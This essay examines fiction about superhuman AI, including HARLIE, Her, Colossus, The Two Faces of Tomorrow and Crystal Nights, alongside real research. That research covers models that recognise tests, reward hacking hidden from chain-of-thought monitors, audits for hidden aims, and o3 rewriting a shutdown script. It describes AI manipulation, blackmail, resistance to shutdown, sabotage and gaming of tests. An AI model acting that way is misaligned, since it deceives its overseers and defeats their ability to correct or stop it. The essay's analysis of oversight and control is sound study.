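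Vinge's phrase is more exact than Skynet's "geometric rate" because it gives a doubling time. If each second feels as long to the machine as its whole life so far, the time it has experienced doubles every second and grows 1,024-fold in ten seconds. Vinge also writes that ten seconds bring more change than ten thousand years of human civilisation, which is over 30 billion times our pace. A machine that started at our pace and doubled it every second would reach that speed in about 35 seconds, so the two descriptions are compatible.

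Once the danger is over, the pace slows again, and the machine has to wait minutes and hours, an "enormous stretch of time" by its standards, to build equipment. Few stories acknowledge this delay, and doing so makes the machine's earlier speed easier to believe.

But the clock doesn't show how well the machine thinks. Vinge made this point himself a year later with his example of the speeded-up dog. When his narrator tries to describe the machine's inner life, he lists emotions, starting with elation and horror and ending with relief. He warns that these are only approximations, but they are much the same emotions any villain would feel after nearly losing.

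The machine also makes a very human mistake: it concentrates on one ship, a frigate, and hardly notices the freighter that gets away. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* interprets the frigate as a decoy and places the weapon that can stop the machine aboard the freighter. Without the mistake, the novel would end in the prologue, so Vinge has to explain why a superintelligence would make it. He gives the machine blind spots that somebody planted in it long ago.

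The other parts of the prologue show the machine through smaller minds. Copies of two of the humans, Sjana and Arne, live in the same network and talk to each other in ordinary sentences. They notice the machine only as a shadow that passes over them and interrupts their thoughts. This conveys its size better than the emotions do, since Vinge only has to imagine being small and frightened.

Vinge keeps such minds far away for most of the book. The critic John Clute (2020), in an introduction to the novel, describes how it divides the galaxy into four zones with different physical laws. Godlike minds can arise only in the outermost zone, the Transcend, and civilisations that become godlike tend to disappear from the story. At the climax, when a man briefly shares such a mind, the narrator again says that description is impossible and compares the experience to standing on a beach where the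 grains of sand are planets and stars. The generally admiring matt.sh review calls this vagueness the most frustrating part of the novel.

### The family that stays human

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) also describes the event as it happens, but from outside. The novel follows three generations of one family as machines take apart the inner planets to build a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers powered by a star's light. The family members can copy themselves into computers and return in new bodies, but as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* notes, they keep their essential humanity, and this lets the reader share their point of view.

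Stross tells the reader about the new minds mainly through what the family loses, which is also how the family learns about them. The machines develop a form of trade called Economics 2.0 that no unaltered human can take part in. People retreat to the outer solar system and finally plan to leave it.

This approach keeps human concerns in the story and makes the scale of the change clear. It can't show that the machines are especially clever, though, because a huge automated economy that bought up all the matter within reach would drive people out just as surely even if it were stupid.

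Stross also uses one of the options in Vinge's list, the superhuman character in disguise. The family's robot cat, Aineko, gets repeated upgrades and turns out to have been manipulating its owners for years. Because Aineko usually talks like a sarcastic pet, Stross can write its dialogue easily. Readers discover its intelligence later, when they learn that earlier events served its plans.

### Two lectures and a silence

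The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took a risk by letting the machine speak at length. His *Golem XIV* (1981) consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer that the American military built for strategy and that has lost interest in war. Lem presents the book as an academic publication. The mock title page in the 2019 Polish edition gives the publisher as Indiana University Press and the year as 2047, and lists a foreword and an afterword by invented scholars.

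The reader gets only two of the lectures, the inaugural one about humanity and another in which Golem discusses itself. The second is listed as Lecture XLIII in the English version, in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, so Golem has apparently given dozens of others that Lem did not have to write.

A lecture suits the problem because a good lecturer simplifies. Golem is speaking to humans, so the reader can't expect to hear its most difficult thoughts. Lem also tries to make Golem unlike a person. He explains on his official website that he came to think a mind could exist without a personality, which is why Golem regards imitating a particular character as a constraint.

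Golem's ideas still had to come from Lem, so Golem can only be as clever as Lem was with plenty of time to revise. Lem says that he shares many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man, though Golem states them with more emphasis and pathos. He doesn't share Golem's belief that human emotions are redundant. Lem was a formidable thinker, and the lectures give the reader arguments, which none of the other methods do. But if a reader finds a flaw in one of these arguments, it is a flaw in the superintelligence's reasoning.

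Lem deals with this by adding a second computer, HONEST ANNIE. Cannonball Read (2021) recounts that Annie has apparently become even more powerful than Golem and has stopped communicating with its creators. Golem tells its audience that Annie is far above it, so the reader can imagine a scale with humans at the bottom, Golem in the middle and Annie at the top, while Lem only has to write dialogue for Golem. Eventually Golem stops speaking too, and the scholar who writes the afterword can only guess what became of the two machines. The operating systems in the film *Her* (2013) leave in a similar way.

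Silence is the safest way to portray a superior mind because a silent character can't say anything stupid. But a broken computer would also be silent, so Lem has Golem vouch for Annie's intelligence, without which her silence would tell the audience very little.

### Whether the reader needs to understand

Campbell assumes in his objection that an author has to supply a superhuman character's thoughts. Vinge generalizes this assumption in the notes to his collected stories. He writes that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that we are in the dog's position with superintelligence. Stephens, writing about *Marooned in Realtime*, goes further and calls it meaningless even to try to perceive what became of the vanished people.

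This seems too strong. A beginner who watches a chess engine play a grandmaster may not understand any of its moves but will recognise the checkmate. We can likewise use Elo ratings to predict the score without predicting any of the moves. Yudkowsky has used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the way we become less able to predict a player's moves, but more confident that it will win, as it gets cleverer.

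In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but AlphaGo went on to win. A novelist could use the scene almost unchanged, because the result shows that the machine was right and the experts were wrong without describing what the machine was thinking.

Vinge had already written a scene of this kind in "Bookworm, Run!". Norman suddenly feels that the Soviet spies in the area are better organised than the American government believes. Vinge compares this feeling to the hunches that heroes seem to pull out of thin air, and gives only a few of the facts behind it. He then makes the deduction look brilliant by having Norman go to the home of a known and incompetent spy and find a second man there whom nobody had suspected.

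An author knows the answer in advance, can spend a month on a problem that a character solves in a second, and decides whether the character's plan succeeds. Authors can therefore show the results of greater intelligence without having it themselves, as detective writers do all the time.

A writer can make anything succeed, so a character's success is convincing evidence of intelligence only when the author has first made the problem clear and given readers time to try to solve it and fail. Checkmate impresses us because we already know the rules and know that the opponent was trying to prevent it. In Brown's *Answer*, the lightning bolt shows that the computer is powerful but not that it is clever, because we have no idea what it had to overcome.

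People can trust a result without following all of the reasoning behind it, as the proof of Kepler's conjecture shows. In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated what he believed was the densest way to pack equal spheres, and for almost four centuries nobody could prove him right. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on computer calculations too extensive to check by hand, and the referees said they could not fully certify it. In 2014 a project led by Hales finished a version in which software had verified every step.

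A machine's purposes are harder to portray than its results. We can see that a chess engine has won because we know its goal, but nobody knows what the vanished people in *Marooned in Realtime* wanted, so nothing they left behind could count as a success or a failure. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* approaches this difficulty through the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between technological prediction and prophecy. It places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two, because people regard the event both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. A story in which a machine proves a theorem or breaks a code is closer to prediction, since a reader can ask whether a machine could do it. Annie's silence is much closer to prophecy, because it would be consistent with anything Annie did or failed to do.

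## Trusting a machine that has outgrown its makers

Golem's audience has only Golem's word that Annie is the smarter of the two. People in many other stories also must decide whether to believe a machine that has outgrown them, and their best evidence is usually how it behaved before it changed. Heinlein's Mannie trusts Mike because they are friends, and OpenBrain in *AI 2027* relies on Agent-4 while Agent-4 is deceiving the company. An upgrade weakens this evidence because the new system may have different goals from the old one, and it may predict people well enough to show its judges whatever they hope to see.

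Trusting such a machine raises three separate questions: whether it is honest, whether it still has the aims it had before, and whether anyone can tell. A machine could honestly announce that its aims had changed, or keep its old aims and lie about them, and its makers might be unable to check in either case. David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is mainly about honesty, and Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is mainly about aims. In both, people learn the most important facts too late to act on them.

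### HARLIE's proposal

Human Analogue Computers designed HARLIE to be self-aware and to program himself, so his self-awareness surprises nobody. David Auberson, a research psychologist, looks after him and talks to him by keyboard. HARLIE is hard to understand from the start. *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (Novotny, 2019) quotes a scene in which Auberson asks what the problem is and HARLIE types back a verse about circles that never end. Novotny explains that HARLIE is trying to make sense of the irrational human race. HARLIE also asks Auberson what human existence is for, and Auberson has no answer.

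The company's directors are worried about money, and the newest of them, Carl Elzer, suggests shutting HARLIE down and selling his parts. Elzer and the chairman, Dorne, have already made up their minds, but they tell Auberson to prove that HARLIE can make a profit, and HARLIE takes this seriously. From then on his survival depends on the impression he makes, so his good behaviour is much weaker evidence that he can be trusted. One reader on the Goodreads page for *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One* asks whether he would deceive people to save his life.

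HARLIE is already keeping secrets. He has been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them, and writing to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose invention made him possible. Auberson finds out about both before the directors vote. But Novotny thinks HARLIE wants Auberson to know about the computers, because HARLIE openly plays matchmaker between Auberson and Dorne's secretary, Annie Stimson. If so, the discovery is less reassuring than it seems, because Auberson has learned what HARLIE was willing to reveal and can't tell how much more there is.

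HARLIE then answers the directors' demand for a profit with 180,000 feet of printed specifications for a far larger machine, the Graphic Omniscient Device, or G.O.D., which would give him access to all knowledge and let him solve every human problem. On the 11-inch pages common in computer printing, the specifications would fill about 196,000 pages. One person would need 409 days to read them at a page a minute, eight hours a day. Four hundred engineers could finish in about a day, but each would see only a small piece of the design, and none could tell whether the whole machine would do what HARLIE claimed.

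The directors approve the plan anyway. Kroft, whom HARLIE has been writing to in secret, turns out to be a major shareholder and bullies them into accepting it. HARLIE's makers discover only afterwards that G.O.D. will be useful mainly to HARLIE, who has been manipulating events all along.

HARLIE may have achieved this result without telling an outright lie. Every page of the specifications could be correct, because his makers' mistake is about whom the machine is for. A test of honesty that checks only for false statements would miss this. His aims may not have changed, either. Throughout the book he wants to survive and to understand things, and the people around him have assumed that this would also be good for them.

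Gerrold rewrote the novel in 1988, and a reader on Goodreads says he changed the ending. Eden (2022), in *Book Review*, finds the revised HARLIE's ability to reason and blackmail nightmarish. A longer essay on the revised version, also called *Book Review*, describes Auberson's anger at the blackmail. It also says that only HARLIE realises that G.O.D. will make him as remote from people as God is. HARLIE dislikes the prospect because he will lose his connection with Auberson and the others. That connection is also Auberson's main reason for trusting him.

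*Book Review* complains that HARLIE, who has supposedly read almost everything, never warns Auberson about well-known objections to his plans. Auberson promises the directors that G.O.D. will give answers of absolute certainty, and HARLIE doesn't correct him. *Book Review* attributes this silence to Gerrold's own ignorance of the objections. That is probably right, but HARLIE also has a motive to keep quiet, since he needs the directors to vote for G.O.D. Neither Auberson nor the reader can tell whether HARLIE doesn't know the objections or would rather not mention them.

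Elzer is the only character who seriously resists, and he asks whether HARLIE is sane. According to the essay, his suspicion is more than warranted, although his reasons are bad. Gerrold makes him so greedy and unpleasant that the other characters, and probably most readers, find it easy to ignore his question.

### Samantha's 8,316 conversations

In *Her*, a lonely man named Theodore Twombly buys a new operating system, which names itself Samantha. In their first conversation, she tells him that she is constantly evolving through her experiences. They fall in love. Samantha picks out the best of the letters he writes for a living and sends them to a publisher without asking him. The publisher likes them and Theodore is delighted, so he has no reason to mind that she didn't ask.

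For much of *Her*, Theodore can understand his operating system, Samantha, fairly well, because she is curious, jealous and unsure of herself. Then she introduces him to a simulation of the philosopher Alan Watts, which other operating systems have created, and asks whether he would mind if she and Watts talked "post-verbally". Theodore says he wouldn't and goes for a walk. From then on, she has conversations he could not follow even if she let him listen.

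Some time later Samantha disappears. Theodore panics and runs through the city until she comes back and explains that she and other operating systems have written an upgrade that lets them run without matter. She had sent him an email about it. He sits down at the subway entrance, sees strangers talking to their own devices, and asks whether she is talking to anyone else. She is talking to 8,316 others. When he asks whether she loves any of them, she says she loves 641.

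Theodore hears this as a betrayal, which it would be from a human. A person who divided a 16-hour day equally among 8,316 people would have about seven seconds for each. But Samantha can hold all these conversations at once, so he may be getting as much of her attention as he ever did. She tells him the others don't make her love him any less. His experience of relationships helped him understand her before, but he can't use it to judge whether this is true, because nobody he has known could love 641 people at once.

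Samantha is more honest than HARLIE. She answers Theodore's questions directly and has nothing to gain from deceiving him. But she admits that she began to fall in love with the others weeks earlier and hadn't known how to tell him. If Theodore had not asked, he might have gone on believing that she loved only him, since her voice and her manner towards him showed no sign of the others.

Her aims are a harder case. She says that she is still his but has become many other things as well. Her love for him has apparently survived the upgrade, so she would pass a test that checked only whether she still loved him. But she now cares about many other things, and this has changed how much that love matters by comparison. The same could happen to any machine that kept its original aims and added others. A machine that still wanted to help its makers might do very little for them if it had thousands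 of other things to do.

Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) count this among the least apocalyptic AI failures in fiction and consider most of the people involved better off. They classify the harm as emotional, and the failure as accidental and very difficult to prevent.

Calling the failure in *Her* "accidental" seems too generous. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have but didn't. The company in the film advertises its product as a consciousness that will listen to its owner and understand him, so it could have expected some customers to fall in love with the product. Samantha's first conversation with Theodore also gave fair warning that she would change.

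### Systems that recognise a test

Theodore never tests Samantha, and HARLIE's makers have no test that would reveal what G.O.D. is for. Developers of real AI systems do run tests, but a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all upgraded machines are safe and never misbehave. The others misbehave in one test out of ten if they don't realise it is a test, and behave perfectly if they do. We give a machine 50 tests, and it passes them all.

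| Share of tests that an unsafe machine recognises | Chance that it passes all 50 | Probability that a machine which passed is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Half | 7.7% | 93% |
| 90% | 61% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, we learn nothing from the tests. In the row above it, we would need about 525 passes to be as confident as we are after 50 in the first row. The calculation also assumes that the machine stays the same. If it is upgraded after the tests, the results apply only to the old version, and the new one may recognise more of the tests.

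A program does not need to be clever or conscious for this to happen. Scott and Yampolskiy list several evolved programs that found loopholes in their rules. A striking case comes from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was evolving small programs that copied themselves and wanted to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

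The programs got faster anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to use their speed only some of the time, so some of them passed the tests. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in the main environment.

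Language models can recognise tests too. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records from tests and from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Tests often contain clues, such as a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave or a company whose details are slightly inconsistent.

It is harder to find out whether recognising a test changes what a model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, investigated this in September 2025. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became much rarer, but the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to remove this suspicion, covert actions became more common again.

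In a related experiment, Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and bad behaviour increased in some cases. Some of the good behaviour in both experiments therefore depended on the model's belief that it was in a test. The rest may well have been genuine, and a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily trying to fool anyone. It may treat the situation as an exercise in which nobody can be hurt, which would be dangerous if it mistook a real situation for a test.

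### Reading what a model thinks

Another way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which often contains remarks it would not put in the answer. If HARLIE had left a record like this, Auberson might have found out before the vote what G.O.D. was for.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught much more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the first model often wrote down what it planned to do.

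The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning contained such plans. It cheated less at first, but with further training it went on cheating and stopped writing about it. The penalty had made the written reasoning less useful for detecting cheating, so a developer who wants to rely on that reasoning has good reason not to penalise a model for what it writes there.

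Written reasoning can also leave things out without any such penalty. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In most such cases, the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint and justified the answer in some other way.

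Reading a model's reasoning can still be useful. A hint can influence a model without it thinking about the hint in words, just as people are often unaware of what has influenced them. But a long and complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing any of it down. Reading the reasoning should therefore work best on elaborate schemes like HARLIE's, as long as the model still needs words to think them through.

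That condition may not last. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing, or is about to do, from its reasoning and actions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The decrease bears on the third question, whether anyone can tell if a model is honest and what it is aiming at. It isn't direct evidence about Astra's honesty or aims, but it makes the first two questions harder to answer.

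In fiction the change is more abrupt. Samantha starts talking post-verbally in the middle of a conversation, and Agent-3 and Sable think in lists of numbers. A real developer might take the same step because a model that didn't have to put every thought into words could be faster and cheaper.

### When trust could grow with capability

People should not necessarily trust a machine less as it becomes more capable. A more capable machine can help them check its work, and checking tools, such as the proof-checking program Lean, can also improve.

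A machine can also learn to make its work easier to check. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a strong model to solve mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could verify. People found its solutions easier to judge too. HARLIE could surely do something similar. He could have given the directors a short account of what G.O.D. would do for each party, and tests that an outsider could run on each part. Instead he prints 180,000 feet of detail, and his failure to offer anything easier might have made the directors suspicious.

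Another method is to have two machines argue. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges had not read. Two copies of a model that could see the story defended different answers and quoted passages in support. The judges chose the right answer much more often than they did without help. They became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, because each debater could expose the other's mistakes.

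The judges in the debate could rely on the quotations being real, which was an important advantage over the situation in Gerrold's novel. Nobody has a text that contains the right answer about a machine like G.O.D. Two copies of the same system might also share an aim and agree not to mention it.

Researchers have begun to test whether they can discover a model's aims directly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, which is roughly Auberson's position with HARLIE. The result is encouraging, although the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was not much cleverer than they were.

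So there is a reasonable case that trust could grow with capability, but only if the tools keep up. Developers would have to retest each new version and watch how it behaves in use, as Ofria eventually did. They might also have to accept a slower model whose reasoning they can read. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor.

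The checker also has to be independent of the machine it checks. In *AI 2027*, the older and weaker Agent-3 finds signs of Agent-4's sabotage. HARLIE's makers would have trouble finding an independent checker, because he has been reprogramming other companies' computers and they don't know which ones they can still trust. Theodore could have asked another operating system to explain what was happening to Samantha, but by the time he needs to, the others are changing too.

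## Attempts to control or switch off the machine

In *Her*, Theodore never tries to stop Samantha from leaving. In other stories, people try to stop a machine they no longer trust. To succeed, they have to decide in advance what the machine may access, notice when it becomes more capable than they expected, agree to act, and have a switch that works. Without a switch, they fail even if they do everything else right. If each of the four steps independently has a 90% chance of going well, all four go well only 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

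In several of these stories, people notice the change and try to stop the machine. Skynet's operators try to shut it down, and in "Answer" Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning fuses it. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), people notice the change quickly and two enemy governments agree to act, but they have already given up the means to do it. In Branwen's story, nobody is watching at 3 a.m., so the change is noticed too late.

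### A computer built without a switch

Charles Forbin designs the computer Colossus to control the nuclear missiles of the United States and its allies. In the film, it sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a barrier of radiation around it. The president tells the world that it is the perfect defence. In 1967, Kirkus Reviews quoted a line from the novel that "no human being can touch Colossus."

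The makers of Colossus left out an off switch on purpose. Nuclear deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that an attack will bring retaliation, and a president might hesitate or die before giving the order. An enemy agent could also use a switch, and in Jones's novel one of the duty chiefs in the Colossus programming office is a Soviet spy. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make their threats more believable by giving up the freedom to back down, for example by burning the bridges behind them.

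Forbin's government gave up more control than it needed to for deterrence. Suppose an attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from attacking. Attacking would not be worth the risk if retaliation were more than 1% likely, so a switch that cut the likelihood from 100% to 50% would hardly weaken the deterrent. A sealed machine can also make mistakes that nobody can stop. If it had a 1% chance each year of launching its missiles in error, it would have a 26% chance of doing so within 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

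The designers could have divided control of the off switch among seven officials, with any five able to use it together. A single spy could then neither turn Colossus off nor prevent the others from doing so.

In the film, Colossus first announces that there is another system, a similar Soviet computer called Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large project but didn't know what it was. Forbin says that Colossus may be "built better than we thought," and his team soon finds that its computing power has grown about 200-fold. In the novel, according to Worlds Without End's *Colossus*, it runs over a hundred times faster than its makers anticipated. The scientists notice the jump, but HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (41)* points out that they respond as if the machine were merely exceeding expectations.

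Colossus then asks for a link to Guardian, which nobody programmed it to do, and Forbin at first suspects a prank by his staff. He reasons that if the computer is still under control, it will repeat an ignored request every half hour. He refuses the link and tells Colossus not to ask again. Half an hour passes in silence, and the team concludes that they are still in charge. This is a poor test, because a machine biding its time would also have obeyed such a small order.

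The president eventually allows the link because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. According to the transcript in Polster and Ross's *Colossus-the Forben Project (1970)*, Colossus starts with the multiplication table, and Forbin jokes with the head of the CIA about whether multiplication is classified. In less than an hour Colossus has reached calculus, and a team member calls the pace "five years of CalTech in 15 seconds." Taken literally, that is over ten million times as fast as a student.

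Forbin isn't alarmed, because he has a printout that he can analyse later. After a few hours, his team finds a new statement of gravitation in it. But people can't use the printout to control the two computers, because in the time they take to understand one page, the computers make centuries of progress.

The American and Soviet leaders become alarmed, mainly because the machines may be trading military secrets, and they agree to cut the link at the same moment. Politically, this cooperation between Cold War enemies is the most surprising part of the story. In one ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the committee votes to continue.

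Both computers demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The leaders then restore the link. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other one destroys the oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

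The leaders can disconnect the cable, which is a switch of a kind, but it fails because the machines can punish them for using it. Forbin's mistake came much earlier, when he gave the same computer the missiles and the power to decide when to fire them. Both governments lie to the public about what happened. The Americans announce that a missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite, so nobody outside a small circle can help decide what to do.

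The later attempts in the film are too slow or too easy to detect. Forbin's team tries to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and Colossus has the responsible programmers shot. The two governments also start replacing the triggers in their warheads with fakes, a job that should take three years. Colossus has been watching the work and detonates two of the missiles.

SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the emotionless Colossus with the neurotic HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). A more practical difference is that an astronaut can enter the room that holds HAL's memory. HAL learns of the plan to disconnect him by reading lips and kills all of the crew except Dave Bowman. Bowman gets back into the ship and removes the memory modules by hand while HAL, unable to stop him, pleads with him.

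### An experiment on a space station

James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) depicts an experiment to test whether a machine can be switched off. In the mid-twenty-first century, a computer network called TITAN runs much of civilisation and can barely keep up. An upgrade would let it make more decisions by itself. The novel opens with an accident on the Moon. People ask a computer to clear a ridge quickly, and it bombards the ridge with rock, nearly killing a survey team.

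The computer is not hostile to the surveyors. According to LibraryThing, Hogan's point is that a machine can be a menace without being aware of humans, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. The machine only has to find out by experiment that some action helps it reach its goal.

In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the scientist Raymond Dyer wants to know whether people could still turn TITAN off before anyone upgrades it. His team builds a self-aware system named Spartacus, gives it a survival instinct and puts it in charge of a space station with many repair drones. According to FictionDB, the team then tries to shut Spartacus down to see how far it will go to defend itself. Dyer doesn't expect serious trouble, but Spartacus shows more initiative than he anticipated.

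In the manga version of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, as Dark Horse describes it, people escalate their attacks on the AI system, Spartacus, and can destroy the whole station as a last resort. Even so, Spartacus might take the fight to Earth.

This is the most carefully engineered attempt in any of these stories. Dyer's team limits what Spartacus can reach, watches it constantly and agrees to act before there is an emergency, so the only doubt is whether the switch will work. Giving Spartacus a survival instinct is also sensible. Engineers test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry, and a shutdown that works on a machine built to resist it should also work on a more passive one.

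Escalating the attacks is a problem, though, because Spartacus can learn from each one. Suppose the station has 40 power lines, and the team can cut ten a day while the drones repair six. The station loses a net four lines a day and has no power after ten days. If the earlier, gentler attacks have taught Spartacus to repair 12 a day, the station never loses power. The tests may therefore make Spartacus much harder to shut down than it was at the start. Dyer could reply that a network on Earth would also have time to learn, so he needs to know how quickly it would do so.

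Success on the station would not prove that people could shut down TITAN. They can evacuate the station and blow it up, but they depend on TITAN, so switching it off might do as much harm as leaving it on. A government would find it very hard to order a shutdown on suspicion alone. The Lunar Authority in Heinlein's novel has the same problem with Mike, who runs the air supply.

The experiment also raises a moral question if Spartacus is conscious, because Dyer has given it a wish to live in order to see how hard it will fight for its life. He has a strong justification, since billions of people may depend on the answer, but an ethics committee would at least want to know whether he could learn the same thing from a system that felt nothing.

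### Why a machine might resist

In Hogan's premise, as SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) summarises it, intelligence probably brings self-awareness, self-awareness brings a survival instinct, and that instinct leads the machine to remove threats such as humans. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off even without self-awareness or a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

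There is some evidence that real AI systems resist being switched off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the shutdown program so that it could carry on. It did this much less often, but still occasionally, when told to allow the shutdown. Nobody designed o3 to preserve itself, but it may have learned in training to get past anything that stopped it from finishing a task.

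In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason to accept an off switch. Suppose a machine's only goal is to benefit its owner, and it estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which value is correct.

- If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
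- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If the owner never chooses wrongly, the machine does best by leaving the switch in the owner's hands, because the owner's decision contains information the machine lacks. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10*e*, which is better than going ahead only when *e* is below 40%. A machine that was 95% sure of its plan would expect 9 from going ahead and 9.5 − 10*e* from asking, so it should ask only if its owner is wrong less than 5% of the time.

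This result suggests that a machine that suddenly becomes much more capable, as in these stories, will probably have less reason to accept being switched off, because it will be surer of its plans and trust its owner's judgement less. Colossus is an extreme case because it is certain that it can prevent war better than people can. The calculation assumes that the machine wants what its owner wants. A machine with other aims would have no use for its owner's opinion, and its makers would need a switch that works without its cooperation.

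### A switch that its owner does not want to use

Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008) has such a switch. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, has secretly acquired a crystal processor far faster than any other computer. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation. She tells him that AI is "a maze, not a highway", so speed alone won't produce it. He answers that he can use the speed to evolve minds.

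Julie objects that evolution works by failure and death, and that Daniel has no right to inflict so much suffering. He replies that if he doesn't do it, somebody with worse intentions will. She asks how his project would prevent theirs, and he has no real answer. She leaves, and he hires Lucien Crace, who made his name with a website that generates excuses for eating unhealthy food.

Their creatures, the Phites, are crab-like animals in a simulated world called Sapphire. When one group shows promise, Lucien erases ten million others. He and Daniel cause famines to force the Phites to develop language, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. When the Phites finally begin to talk, Daniel finds "grief" in a list of their topics. That night he orders an end to death, and then has to end births too because he can't afford enough crystals for a growing population.

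From then on, Daniel tries to control what the Phites think. A program called the Thought Police, which runs on its own crystal, spreads ideas he finds useful and stops the Phites' laments for their lost children from travelling far.

Daniel has the most effective off switch in any of these stories. He can freeze Sapphire whenever he likes, and the Phites can't resist or even notice. He freezes it for 18 months while his team writes the Thought Police. Later the Phites learn to improve their own brains and start to use a language that Daniel's software can't translate. Lucien freezes Sapphire before telling Daniel about this, only three hours after his last briefing. At full speed the Phites think millions of times faster than people, and at one million times, three hours would give them about 340 years.

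Daniel's team notices the jump and promptly stops the machine. While Sapphire is frozen, they spend six months studying the new language and hire a dozen more linguists, but make no progress. Daniel then restarts Sapphire because competing technologies are catching up, and relies on Phites who still use the old language to explain what the others are doing. The failure is more political than technical. Daniel believes that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable, so every month that Sapphire stays off seems to him to help his rivals.

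Daniel also chooses an informant, Primo, and tells him the truth about Sapphire. Primo immediately asks why Daniel doesn't stop time until he has a bigger computer, with room for children. Daniel says he can't, because he needs the Phites to design it. He could stop them without harming them, but they would do no work for him while stopped.

Daniel finally gives the Phites a small laboratory in the real world and forbids Lucien to slow them down while they use it. Daniel has six atomic physicists, and the Phites have about a thousand times as many experts. Within a day the Phites have rediscovered most of known particle physics. The Thought Police would stop them if they tried to leave through the data link, and would raise the alarm if they started a fusion reaction. Instead, the Phites create a small new universe and pull the crystals into it.

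The mistake is realistic even though the physics is fanciful, because a list of forbidden exits covers only those that somebody has thought of. Lucien tells Daniel to run, but Daniel hesitates in the lift and ends up with burns to 60% of his body. For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a minute's hesitation would last nearly two years.

Most readers seem to side with the Phites. Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of reviews, quotes one reader who couldn't help cheering when they escaped. Aaron (2009), in *Aaron's Story Recommendation of the Week*, calls the story an update of Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), in which a scientist breeds tiny creatures that live very fast and threatens to kill them unless they solve his problems.

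Egan's story is much more concerned with the ethics of control than the other two are. It also suggests that switching off a machine need not be cruel, even if the machine is conscious. Freezing the Phites doesn't harm them as long as Daniel restarts them, whereas the famines, erasures and censorship harm them a great deal. A developer who isn't sure whether a system can suffer would therefore do better to pause it than to delete it or keep it working.

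But Daniel decides whether the Phites are conscious, and his billions of dollars and twenty years of planning depend on the answer. He tells himself that their suffering is shallow until he reads about their grief. By then, most of the dead can't be recovered. Julie avoids this by settling the question before anyone starts, and she loses a chance to use the fastest computer in the world as a result.

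### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

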